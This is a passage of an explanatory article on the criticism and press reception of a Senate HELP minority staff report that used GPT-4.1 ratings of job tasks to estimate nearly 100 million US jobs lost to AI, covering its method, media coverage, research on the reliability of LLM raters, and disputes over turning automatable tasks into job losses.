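# Criticism and reception of the Sanders HELP minority report on AI job losses

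## How the report reached its figure and how the press carried it

On October 6, 2025, aides to Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont published a 25-page report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs (97 million before rounding) within ten years. The aides asked an OpenAI large language model to rate thousands of job tasks, then did their own calculations to convert the ratings into job losses. News sites reported the number the same day. Critics have since disputed both the model's ability to judge such a question and the conversion of task ratings into job losses.

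Minority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) wrote the report. Senate committees have separate staffs for the majority and the minority. The majority party supplies the chair, who at the time was Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. The minority's senior member, called the ranking member, has his own aides and can publish their work without a committee vote. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was the ranking member and ordered the report. Neither the Senate nor the full committee adopted it.

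### From job tasks to 97 million

The staff wanted to know what would happen if employers used "artificial labor," their term for AI and automation that take the place of workers. They began with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Their list had 867 occupations, 774 of which had detailed task data. Those 774 occupations involved 15,638 tasks, or about twenty each, of which 11,905 were core and 3,733 were supplemental. In a footnote, the staff say they left out some military and creative jobs, but they don't list them.

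The staff then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to put each task in one of four classes, according to what AI technology could do with it over the next ten years: impossible to automate, automatable with a human in the loop (a person who checks or steers the machine), partially automatable, or fully automatable. They worded "AI technology" to include neural networks, machine learning and automated machines in any combination, which helps explain why stockroom and warehouse jobs rank so high in the results. They cited a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, on how many job tasks language models could affect, as the research they were building on.

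For each occupation the staff then combined the ratings into one automation score, counting a core task twice as heavily as a supplemental one. They converted the score into the percentage of workers displaced, meaning workers who lose their jobs because a machine does the work. They multiplied that percentage by the occupation's 2023 employment, which they took from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and added up the results. If S is an occupation's score, E its employment, and f the rule that turns a score into a share of workers displaced, then:

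total jobs lost = the sum, over all occupations, of f(S) × E

For drivers of heavy trucks, f(S) came out at 47%. On a workforce of about 2.2 million, that makes 1,031,940 jobs. Some other results:

| Occupation | Share of the occupation replaced | Jobs replaced in ten years (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter staff | 89% | 3.31 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2.46 |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 0.99 |
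| Software developers | 54% | 0.92 |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 47% | 1.03 |
| Registered nurses | 40% | 1.31 |

The staff printed twenty such rows, ranked by number of jobs, so the list favors large occupations. The twenty rows total about 32 million jobs. The other two thirds of the 97 million are in occupations for which the staff gave no results.

The printed rows appear to count some workers twice. Dividing jobs replaced by share replaced gives the workforce that the staff must have used, which is about 3.9 million for both home health aides (1,574,601 jobs, 40%) and personal care aides (973,098 jobs, 25%). The Bureau's main occupational survey has a single employment count for the two occupations together, and the staff seem to have applied that combined count to each. If so, the total is too high by roughly 1 to 1.6 million. That is minor next to 97 million, but a published spreadsheet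 would have exposed the error.

The report ends with a one-page conclusion about living costs and corporate power, and has no appendix or spreadsheet. The staff did not publish the prompt they gave GPT-4.1 or the numerical value they attached to each class, so it is unclear whether a task that needs a human in the loop scored lower or higher than a partially automatable one. They also left out the rule f, on which the total depends heavily. They described no validation, such as a comparison with human raters or repeated runs, and gave no range around the 97 million. They also did not explain how they treated the 93 occupations that had no detailed tasks.

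The staff openly acknowledged uncertainty in general terms. "The reality is no one knows exactly what will happen," they wrote, and they called the analysis "basic" and subject to "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT." They wrote that the estimate "represents one potential future," one in which corporations push hard for artificial labor. This passage appears in both the summary and the results, but readers cannot tell from it how far off the number might be. It also makes the estimate conditional on corporate behavior, which the method does not seem to take into account. By their own account, the staff asked GPT-4.1 what technology *could* automate, not how aggressively companies would act on that.

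### The other evidence, and the remedies

Nothing else in the report was used to calculate the 97 million figure, though the staff also cited forecasts from others, including Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and several chief executives. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jim Farley of Ford had predicted the loss of half of all US white-collar jobs within a decade. Such statements are evidence of what executives expected, or wanted investors to expect, which can change. By June 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both withdrawn their earlier warnings about jobs.

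The staff also went through company filings and investor calls, and set statements about AI or automation from seven large firms beside each firm's recent layoffs, profits and executive pay. The JPMorgan Chase entry is telling, because the bank told investors that it expected headcount in operations to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. The Microsoft entry proves little, because it puts more than 15,000 layoffs next to a sentence about investing in AI across the company that does not mention staffing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written that the company would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out." The staff printed those words in the full table, but in the summary they kept only his expectation that the corporate workforce would shrink.

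Layoffs at firms that use AI are not necessarily caused by AI. Juliet Schor, a Boston College sociologist who favors much of Sanders's program, made this point at a HELP hearing three days after the report came out. According to MeriTalk (2025), a trade publication on government technology, she urged research into how many current job losses are due to AI, since companies may cite it as a "fairly socially acceptable reason for laying off workers."

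The staff proposed a "robot tax" on large corporations and a 32-hour workweek with no loss of pay. They would also require large firms to distribute at least 20% of their stock to workers and let workers elect at least 45% of the board. Their other proposals include doubling union membership, guaranteeing paid leave and pensions, and banning stock buybacks.

The robot tax drew the most detailed objection. In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argued that nobody has managed to define a robot for tax purposes. His example was the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that low-skilled workers often use on semi-automated lines. He argued that taxing it would push firms toward less automated equipment that does the same job, and that taxes on capital gains,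 corporate income and property already apply to the returns from automation. He also faulted the staff for ignoring several studies in which AI tools helped the weakest performers most, in customer support, legal work and software. The report does omit these studies, but they compare people who use the tools at work, and a narrower gap among those workers does not settle what happens to inequality if many others lose their jobs.

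### How the number traveled

The rounding began in the report's subtitle, which gave the figure as "Nearly 100 Million". *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, published by Sanders's office on the day of release, used that phrase in its headline, gave "up to 97 million jobs" further down, and named a ChatGPT-based model as the source.

Axios broke the story as an exclusive in *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*. After the report's release, The Hill published *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*, and The Daily Beast ran *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs*, a short item that condenses the Axios story and links to it. Fore (2025) covered the report for Fortune in *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone*, and Sullivan, Fast Company's senior writer on AI, covered it in *The US could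 lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*.

| Coverage | ChatGPT named as the source? | Whose report? | Figure in headline | Figure in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes, near the top | "Senate Dem report" | 100 million | nearly 100 million |
| The Hill | Yes, in the fourth paragraph | "Senate report"; then Democratic staffers | almost 100 million | nearly 100 million |
| Fore, Fortune | Only near the end | Sanders's | 100 million | nearly 100 million |
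| Sullivan, Fast Company | Yes, in the first sentence | Sanders and committee staffers | 100 million | nearly 100 million |
| The Daily Beast | Yes, in the second sentence | Senate Democrats | more than 100 million | nearly 100 million |

None of the five printed the number 97 million or named GPT-4.1. All of them disclosed that the staff had used ChatGPT, but they gave very different impressions of its role. Fore cited its use as a sign that Sanders sees some good in AI, saying that his own staff had used ChatGPT "to help compile the list" of jobs at risk. That badly understates its role, since every job loss in the total rests on the model's ratings. The Hill said staffers had asked the chatbot about "certain industries," when they had asked it about tasks, and wrote that workers "will be replaced" where the staff had written "could." Only Sullivan explained the sorting of core and supplemental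 tasks, and only he quoted the staff's caveats. He called the number "provocative and contestable" and doubted that ChatGPT was reliable on the matter, but thought Sanders was right to sound an alarm.

Outlets further from Washington were less precise about who wrote the report. Rowe (2025) called it a "government report" in *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade*, published on the technology site Tech.co. Murphy attributed it to "the US Senate" in *Capitalism and AI pose an existential threat to humanity*, published in the British socialist daily the Morning Star. The trade publication MeriTalk was no more careful. It changed "up to 97 million" to "up to 100 million" on the day of release, and called the document a "congressional report" in its coverage of the hearing.

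Rounding 97 million up to 100 million matters little, since the estimate has no error range. "More than 100 million" is a worse error, because it turns a number that Sanders's office had presented as a maximum into a minimum, and the Daily Beast's own first sentence contradicts it. Calling the document a "Senate report" or a "government report" probably misled readers more. Those labels make the figure sound like the finding of an institution with economists on hand, so readers have less reason to ask how one senator's aides arrived at it.

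### The replies, and Sanders's later use of the figure

OpenAI, whose model supplied the ratings, seems to have made no public reply. The committee's Republicans did not address the figure either. In his opening speech at the October 9 hearing, which the committee published as *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact on American Families*, Cassidy acknowledged that "some jobs may be lost to AI" but said that many people predict AI will create even more. He asked for training and some safeguards, and did not mention the report. MeriTalk reported that another Republican, Jim Banks of Indiana, promised a bill to improve the Labor Department's forecasting. The bill would address the gap in forecasting that the staff had used a chatbot to fill.

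Sanders answered the job-creation argument at the same hearing. He granted that past technological revolutions had often brought more jobs, but said many people who knew more about the subject than he did thought this one would not. Schor, who testified in favor of the 32-hour week, was more guarded. Her written statement (Schor, 2025) reviewed the research on displacement without citing the 97 million figure and concluded, "We really do not know and will not for some time." She still wanted Congress to prepare for the worst case.

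The CHRO Association, which represents chief human resources officers, summarized the report for its members under the words "Tremendous uncertainty," a phrase from the staff's own caveats. It noted the ChatGPT-based model without attacking it, but objected to the politics. It said Sanders's arguments about pay, unions and inequality "are not new," nor are most of his remedies, and that members should expect both parties to use AI regulation to push through older goals. The Lexington Institute, another think tank, was blunter in *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs*, which found "no real-world evidence" for the claims and accused Sanders of using fear of AI to advance a socialist agenda.

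Union leaders shared the report's concern about job losses but did not discuss its figure. Carlos Aramayo, president of UNITE HERE Local 26 in Boston, told the hearing about hotels that had eliminated front desk and switchboard jobs, and about grab-and-go technology that had replaced beer sellers at Fenway Park, some of whom could earn over $500 in tips at a single game. In the spring of 2026, the heads of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the two largest teachers' unions joined Sanders at a press conference on AI and jobs. Shapero's article on the event, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, discusses "killing millions of jobs" but does not mention the report.

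Sanders went further than his staff had. In an op-ed for Fox News on the day the report was released, he listed the percentages for nurses, truck drivers, accountants, teaching assistants and fast food workers, then added, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate." The passage, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reproduced, gave no reason for thinking the figures were too low. The op-ed reached people on the right, including a Fox News columnist who later asked what would follow if Sanders were right about mass layoffs and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, were wrong.

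Sanders later repeated the figure without explaining where it came from. His Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, gives the nearly 100 million jobs and the same five percentages but omits ChatGPT and all of the caveats. He repeated the figure on the Senate floor on February 25, 2026, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There he called the document "a well-researched report," again without mentioning the model, and then announced a bill to halt the development of new AI data centers. That description fits the pages on company filings, which have dozens of footnotes, but it is hard to apply to the 97 million figure because the staff did not disclose much of their method.

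Sanders's second Fox News op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back* (spring 2026), leaves out the 97 million figure. It relies instead on executives' statements and a Stanford study that found a 16% decline in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. In September 2026, at Riverside Church in New York, he spoke of "tens of millions of jobs," according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'* (2026). He had already used that phrase on the day the report came out, in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (2025), and he has not publicly disowned the 97 million, so the vaguer wording does not show that he has retreated from it.

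## Objections to using a chatbot as the judge

The hardest part of the estimate was judging which tasks machines will be able to do by 2035, and the staff left that to GPT-4.1. Several critics from opposite ends of politics thought this alone invalidated the estimate, though for different reasons.

### What the critics said

Sullivan of Fast Company thought ChatGPT was unlikely to have a reliable view of how AI is affecting the workforce today, much less how it will over the next decade. He called the forecasts the staff quoted from executives "(arguably) more reliable," starting with Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. Amodei had withdrawn that warning by mid-2026, which makes Sullivan's preference harder to defend.

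*Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank that wants faster automation, asks, "What the heck does ChatGPT know about this?" It also misdescribes the staff's method. The staff took tasks from O*NET and had GPT-4.1 rate them, but the article faults them for relying on an O*NET ranking of tasks by complexity and assuming that AI would automate the simpler ones. That method would not have needed a chatbot, so this criticism is inconsistent with mocking the staff for using one.

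James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, called the analysis a gimmick in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* (2025). He uploaded the report to ChatGPT, asked whether its methodology was sound, and described the reply as harsh and in line with his own reading. This is weak evidence, because a critic who doubts the chatbot's judgment can't rely much on its verdict. However, readers can check ChatGPT's complaints against the 25-page document, which they can't yet do with a rating of what AI will do by 2035.

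Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a critic on the left, argued in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that nobody should use a language model when forming public policy. He wrote that a model only predicts, chunk by chunk, the text that a user expects to see, so its errors are built in. He also saw Sanders's use of chatbots as a habit, citing a March 2026 video in which Sanders "interviewed" Anthropic's Claude about data privacy.

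Scherer is too quick to judge how often a model's answers are right by how it produces them. Each rating in the Sanders report is one of four labels, which researchers can compare with the labels people give. His rule would forbid the ratings however closely the two matched. But the staff reported no such comparison, so they can't use one to answer him.

In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, published in the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that critiques claims about AI, Muldowney (2025) objected that the staff had used ChatGPT instead of "any real data," had spoken to no workers facing displacement, and had uncritically cited Amodei, Elon Musk and the consultancy McKinsey. But she endorsed the 32-hour week, the robot tax and several other remedies.

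The first charge goes too far. The task lists and employment counts are real government data, and only the ratings that connect them came from a chatbot. The second seems right. The Senate HELP Committee's minority staff listed their sources as economic data, investor transcripts, company filings and ChatGPT. Workers appear mainly through their unions, in examples of contracts that limit automation at ports or the use of AI in acting and video games. The third charge also has some merit. The staff quoted Musk's prediction that "probably none of us will have a job," and elsewhere noted that his pay could depend on selling a million robots, but they did not connect the two. Muldowney and Sullivan disagree about executives, since he thought they were a better source than the chatbot and she thought they were compromised.

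### The precedent

The staff's best defense is that they did not invent the method. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) had already used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rate O*NET tasks, and the staff cited the later journal version. Most of the paper's research team worked at OpenAI.

They asked whether access to a language model would cut the time that a worker needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task got the label E1 if a chatbot alone would do this, E2 if it would take extra software built on the model, and E0 otherwise. (A fourth label, for tasks that need image tools, went in with E2.) Their main score for an occupation, with E1 and E2 standing for the shares of its tasks that got each label, was:

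exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Human raters applied the same rubric. The researchers labeled the activities that clearly needed physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the rest. On the main score, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 65.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.59. Agreement rose to 80.8% when only direct exposure (E1) counted, but that figure overstates how closely GPT-4 matched the human raters. Both gave the E1 label to about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had assigned it at random at that rate. The correlation on that measure was only 0.22.

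Eloundou and colleagues got the 66% figure after adjusting GPT-4's prompt to bring its labels closer to the human ones. When they tried a second wording of the prompt, the two sets of GPT-4 labels matched on 76% of tasks, and the average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26. On the broadest measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the human raters gave that rating to only 15. They reported all this, treated neither the human nor the GPT-4 labels as the truth, and presented the human ratings as their main results.

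The staff kept the skeleton of this method and changed most of what the validation had covered:

| | Eloundou and colleagues | HELP minority staff |
|---|---|---|
| Question about each task | Would the tool halve the time it takes? | Could AI technology automate it? |
| Technology | Language models and software built on them | Those, plus other machine learning and automated machines |
| Period | Early 2023, with software that one could easily imagine | The next ten years |
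| Raters | People and GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |
| Checks | Human comparison, second prompt | None described |
| Rubric or prompt | Printed in full | Not published |
| Weight of core tasks | Double | Double |

The change of technology matters because the 66% comes from GPT-4 judging office software, and is not evidence of how well GPT-4.1 judges robots. The 2023 rubric rated physical work E0, or no exposure, almost by definition, and the study found no exposed tasks for dishwashers or short-order cooks. In the Sanders report, fast food and counter workers top the list of losses, and hand laborers and freight movers come third, with 81% of jobs replaced. Jobs done largely by hand account for about 15 million of the roughly 32 million losses in the printed rows, counting fast food staff, freight movers, stockers, janitors, waiters, truck drivers, assemblers and the two groups of care aides.

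Human raters would not have guaranteed a good forecast either. ITIF cited work from about a decade earlier by the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which put 47% of jobs at risk of automation. As Eloundou and colleagues describe that study, experts labeled the occupations they felt sure about, and a statistical program extended the labels to the rest. According to ITIF, the occupation ranked most at risk, insurance underwriters, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while the one ranked safest, recreational therapists, shrank by 8.9%. Two occupations are a weak test of the forecast, however.

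### Whether the models agree with one another

Researchers can't yet check a forecast for 2035, but they can test whether a different model would have given different ratings. If it would, the report's figure of 97 million jobs depends partly on which chatbot the staff chose.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the Eloundou rubric and identical tasks. The highest mean exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57%. The estimated effect on employment in US counties also depended on which model did the rating, ranging from negative and significant to positive and insignificant.

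Popular accounts of this result conflict. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% and 51% as the lowest and highest shares of occupations with "high direct exposure." *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from her employer, Northwestern University, gives the same numbers as shares of the average job's tasks. Northwestern's version fits the 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure.

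The Sanders report put job losses among accountants and auditors at nearly a million, but AI models have given accountants different exposure ratings. Claude 4.5 rated them highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, according to Northwestern University. The researchers' more basic objection was that "the approach is circular," since the technology being studied is also used to do the measuring. They also warned against updating old scores by running the same rubric on a new model, because each model has its own bias, and the Sanders staff changed the question as well as the model.

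In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from three vendors how far AI could assist with 44 kinds of task in each of 25 British occupation groups. The models ranked jobs in broadly similar order, with correlations between pairs of rankings from 0.74 to 0.92, but they differed widely in how high they scored them. The share of British jobs that scored above one half ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

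Their breakdown of a rating shows what extra checking can and can't fix:

rating = true exposure + bias common to all models + bias of this model + noise

Running the same model repeatedly averages out the noise. Averaging several models also reduces the bias peculiar to any one of them. Henseke and colleagues used nine models and raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96. Neither method removes a bias that every model shares, perhaps because they were all trained on the same optimistic articles about AI, and the researchers say they could not identify such a bias. The staff used one model and described no repeat runs, so their total could include noise and both kinds of bias.

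Random variation in the chatbot's answers is probably the least serious objection. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers, changed more than 20% of labels. But random errors in both directions largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, and Henseke's team found that repeat runs left the ranking of jobs almost unchanged.

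Errors that lean in one direction would not cancel out, and Mouchel and colleagues found signs of such a bias. Models that rated tasks without any evidence gave scores well above the rate at which people used Claude for such work. When the researchers supplied news articles, research abstracts and facts about each workplace, the scores moved closer to actual use, and changing the temperature setting then altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. They argue that ratings made without evidence are unfit for policy, a criticism that applies directly to the staff's method, as far as anyone can tell without seeing the prompt. This doesn't prove that the 97 million figure is too high, because people may not yet use a tool for everything it can do, and nobody can determine from current news what machines will do by 2035.

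Other studies have found closer agreement between AI models used as raters. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) asked how feasible it would be to train an AI system to do each O*NET task by trial and feedback. Their rubric gave zero to any task that needs a body and scored the rest on eight criteria, such as whether a machine can check the result. Their main model's scores correlated at 0.971 and 0.965 with those of two other models. The average occupation scored between 29.0 and 33.1 out of 100, depending on the model, a far smaller gap than Yin's team found. The zeros must account for some of this agreement, since about 44% of tasks got one, but the models also agreed closely on which tasks those were. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which compared fourteen models on Chinese job ads, reported a reliability of 0.81 for a single model's exposure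 scores, on a measure that counts differences in level as disagreement.

The instability of chatbot ratings seems to depend heavily on how precisely the rubric defines the question. Even on rankings, the evidence is mixed. Yin said that her models' rankings "barely correlate," which is hard to reconcile with 0.74 or 0.97. Broad occupation groups and a rubric with clear physical limits may explain part of the difference. None of these studies ran the staff's own prompt, and without it nobody can say whether different models would apply the category "could be partially automated" the same way.

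### Why the level matters for a job total

A ranking is enough to tell whether clerks are more exposed than nurses, but an estimate of total job losses also depends on how high the scores are. If a second model scored every occupation one fifth lower than GPT-4.1 did, the ranking would stay the same but the estimated total would fall. The size of the drop would depend on the staff's undisclosed rule for turning scores into displaced workers.

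This illustration assumes that losses rise in proportion to the score. If GPT-4.1 had the highest score in a 3.6-fold spread like the one Yin's team found, using the lowest-scoring model on the same tasks would have given an estimate of about 27 million lost jobs. If GPT-4.1 had the lowest score, using the highest-scoring model would have given about 350 million, more than twice the number of jobs in the country. The full spread therefore can't apply to the staff's question, and 27 million is no better an estimate than 97 million. Even the smaller gap between 29.0 and 33.1, applied in the same way, would change the total by about 14 million.

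The British range of 0.1% to 38% probably overstates how unstable a total like the staff's is. The British figures count jobs on either side of a cutoff, so a small change in scores can move millions of jobs across it. The staff's total would be similarly sensitive if their conversion rule also had cutoffs, but much less so if the rule was smooth.

The staff could, with little effort, have run the ratings through three or four models and printed the range of results beside the 97 million. One pass over their list takes 15,638 ratings, fewer than the 18,698 that Henseke's team collected for their study. Yin likewise advised in IZA World of Labor that public bodies should not act on a single model's estimate.

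### Asking the workers

Muldowney complains that nobody spoke to workers. She quotes Sophie Song, a researcher and organizer, who said that a report about technology and workers "refuses to include that worker's voice." The complaint is partly about respect, but it is also about measurement, and Eloundou and colleagues agree with her on the latter. They conceded that their raters knew language models but not most of the occupations, and that good labels would require people who do the work or know it in depth.

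The gap matters most for jobs that are hard to split into tasks. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that Yin's models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work. They argue that these jobs depend on judgment, relationships and know-how that task lists don't record. General and operations managers and registered nurses fit that description, and together they account for about 3 million of the job losses in the Sanders report.

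Researchers can consult workers without conducting thousands of interviews. Henseke's team weighted their ratings by how important British workers had said each task was in their own jobs. Mouchel's team used O*NET's worker surveys to estimate each task's share of the job, whereas the staff counted every core task double. Workers' answers would improve the account of what a job consists of, but they would help much less in judging what machines will be able to do in 2035, since a nurse or a truck driver has no special knowledge of that.

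## Objections to turning automatable tasks into lost jobs

Even if GPT-4.1 had rated every task correctly, the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff would still have needed to work out how many workers an employer lets go when a machine can do part of their job. Economists and policy analysts criticized this step more than any other. The staff wrote only that they converted each occupation's score "to a percentage of employees displaced" and did not explain how.

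Pethokoukis thought the staff had assumed that if machines could do 60–70% of a job's tasks, 60–70% of the workers would lose their jobs. He added that the method "gets fuzzy here, so I could be wrong." The printed results are compatible with his guess. The twenty occupations in the table lose between 25% and 89% of their workers, so the staff can't have assumed that each occupation either survives whole or disappears. But they could have scaled the scores up or down before applying them, and the table would look much the same.

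His objection is that automating a task more often changes a job or makes the worker more productive than it eliminates the job. Mark Muro of Brookings Metro made a similar point, telling IBTimes UK that replacement by AI is not equivalent to immediate job loss. The objection does not come only from opponents of Sanders's program. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from Equitable Growth, a think tank concerned with inequality, calls exposure scores "conjecture" and notes that researchers are careful not to link them directly to employment outcomes. The staff did ask what AI could automate, which is closer to displacement than asking what it could speed up, but they still had to estimate how many jobs would be lost as a result.

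### A worked example

The staff's rule is unknown, so this example is only illustrative. A hypothetical occupation has 1.55 million workers, about as many as the staff must have used for accountants and auditors. Machines could fully automate one of its three core tasks, partially automate another, and do the third with a human in the loop. They could also fully automate one of its two supplemental tasks, but no part of the other.

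Suppose that the four classes score 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and that core tasks count double, as they did in the report. Then:

score = [2 × (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) + (1 + 0)] ÷ (2 × 3 + 2) = 5/8 = 62.5%

If the share of workers displaced equals the score, about 969,000 people lose their jobs. Other assumptions give very different totals from the same five ratings:

| Assumption | Share displaced | Jobs lost |
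|---|---|---|
| Classes score 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0; core tasks count double | 62.5% | 969,000 |
| Same class scores, but tasks count by time: 60% of the week for the task with a human in the loop, 10% for each of the others | 46.7% | 723,000 |
| Only full automation counts; core tasks count double | 37.5% | 581,000 |
| Workers lose their jobs only if machines can fully do every task | 0% | 0 |

Rinehart pointed to a similar earlier case, in which a small change in method cut an estimate of job losses from 47% to 9%.

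The last row is close to an objection from Sullivan, who wrote that a task taking up 10% of a worker's time might resist automation and save the worker's job. If a clinic's only receptionist has to be at the desk to calm upset patients, for example, the job survives even if machines can do the rest of it. But if ten clerks at a large firm each spend a tenth of the week on work that machines can't do, the firm can give all of that work to one clerk and lay off the other nine. Sullivan's objection therefore weakens the staff's conversion of tasks into lost jobs most in small workplaces, and in jobs where the task that resists automation is hard to separate from the rest.

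Pooling work in this way also shows what has to be true for a proportional rule to hold. Let *a* be the share of working time that machines take over, and *g* the occupation's future output divided by its present output. If hours per worker stay the same, then:

workers needed = current workers × (1 − a) × g

A proportional rule sets *g* at 1, meaning that customers buy no more of the service after machines make it cheaper. It also treats the score as a share of time, although the staff weighted tasks only as core or supplemental. In the example, where *a* is 62.5%, output would have to grow to 2.7 times today's level for everyone to keep their job.

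### Adoption and the reshuffling of work

Rinehart complained that the model says little about the costs and benefits that firms weigh before they adopt a technology, or about how they reassign tasks afterward. A machine that can do a task displaces nobody until an employer finds it cheaper than a person, once installation, mistakes and supervision are paid for. One could add a term for this to the staff's sum, with A as the share of automatable work that employers actually hand over within ten years:

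total jobs lost = the sum, over all occupations, of f(S) × A × E

Unless the undisclosed rule f already allows for adoption, the staff in effect assumed full adoption (A = 1). If A were one half in every occupation, the estimate would fall from 97 million lost jobs to 48.5 million. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) finds that adoption by firms has accelerated, but unevenly across the economy, so no single value of A is likely to fit every occupation.

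The staff would reply that they described a future in which corporations push ahead aggressively, which means a high A. That is a fair answer if readers take the 97 million as the result of an extreme assumption, but it is weaker because the staff had collected evidence on adoption and didn't use it. They quoted Aurora, a self-driving truck company, telling investors that it could cut its customers' driver costs by about 24–40%. That is a seller's claim, but it bears on whether trucking firms will buy, and the staff don't appear to have used it in estimating a 47% loss among truck drivers. They also cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of corporations planned to downsize because of AI. That figure can't be used as A, because it counts a firm that plans to cut 1% of its jobs the same as one that plans to cut half.

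The JPMorgan Chase forecast shows how much growth and reorganization can affect job losses. The bank described its expected 10% cut in operations staff, alongside growth of more than 25%, as a productivity gain of more than 40%. With no growth, a 40% gain would let the bank do the same work with 29% fewer people, so growth offsets about two thirds of that cut. This ratio can't be applied to the whole economy, because a bank can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which may then need fewer staff.

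### The lump-of-labor dispute

ITIF accused the staff of the "lump-of-labor fallacy," the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so an eliminated job is never replaced. It argued that automation saves money, which reaches people as lower prices, higher wages or higher profits. It said that spending this money creates jobs, some in new occupations but most in existing ones, such as personal training. Sullivan also faulted the staff for ignoring new jobs, but he meant "hybrid" work between people and AI, such as writing prompts and training models.

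The 97 million figure is a gross loss. Counting the jobs that machines eliminate does not require claiming that no others will appear, so the figure does not depend on the fallacy. The error is reading it as a net loss, which the staff made easy by putting "Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million" jobs in their subtitle and offering no estimate of jobs created.

The minority staff addressed this issue, writing that artificial labor could also take the new jobs, and that nobody can tell a laid-off factory worker to learn to code "if artificial labor also takes the coding job." This is a substantive reply to ITIF, whose account works only if people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of what consumers want next. But the staff did not quantify the claim, and by their own table, 46% of software developers' jobs would survive the decade.

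The staff also cited research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found, in the staff's summary, that automation displaced labor faster than new jobs appeared from 1987 to 2016, a reversal of the earlier pattern. ITIF went further than the staff, saying that in no decade since 1850 has technology *directly* created more jobs than it eliminated. It argued that unemployment did not rise for most of that time because the savings from technology paid for more teachers, nurses and insurance agents. The two sides thus agree that machines eliminate more jobs than they directly create, but disagree about whether spending elsewhere will make up the difference.

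The report also cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who attributed 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This suggests that automation can leave people worse off even if they find new work. The finding supports Sanders's concern about inequality better than it supports a forecast of 97 million lost jobs.

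ITIF overstated its case a month later in *An AI Job Apocalypse* (2025), which asserts that there will always be as many jobs as workers except in recessions. But people who lose their jobs and stop looking for work no longer count as workers, so the two numbers could match even if far fewer people were employed. The article also doesn't indicate how long new demand takes to arrive, which matters to someone laid off this year.

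ITIF's argument is also much easier to accept for a modest wave of automation than for the one the staff described. Rinehart put the US workforce at 170 million, so 97 million jobs would be 57% of it. If machines took over that share of all work and hours stayed the same, the economy would have to produce about 2.3 times as much to keep everyone employed. Over ten years, that means growth of nearly 9% a year. Less growth would be enough if people spent their savings mainly on services that machines can't provide, as ITIF expects. ITIF also seems to expect only modest automation, since it stressed the limits of language models and called the productivity gain in a Goldman Sachs forecast "anemic."

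### Comparisons with ordinary job churn

Three critics tried to make the 97 million figure seem smaller by comparing it with the number of jobs Americans lose anyway. Each used a different measure and described it incorrectly.

| Critic | Claim | Closest official series | What the series counts | 97 million over ten years, as a share of the series at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | 4 to 6 million jobs lost a month | Separations | Everyone who leaves a payroll | 16% |
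| Pethokoukis | Nearly 2 million jobs eliminated a month | Layoffs and discharges | People whose employer ends or suspends their job | 46% |
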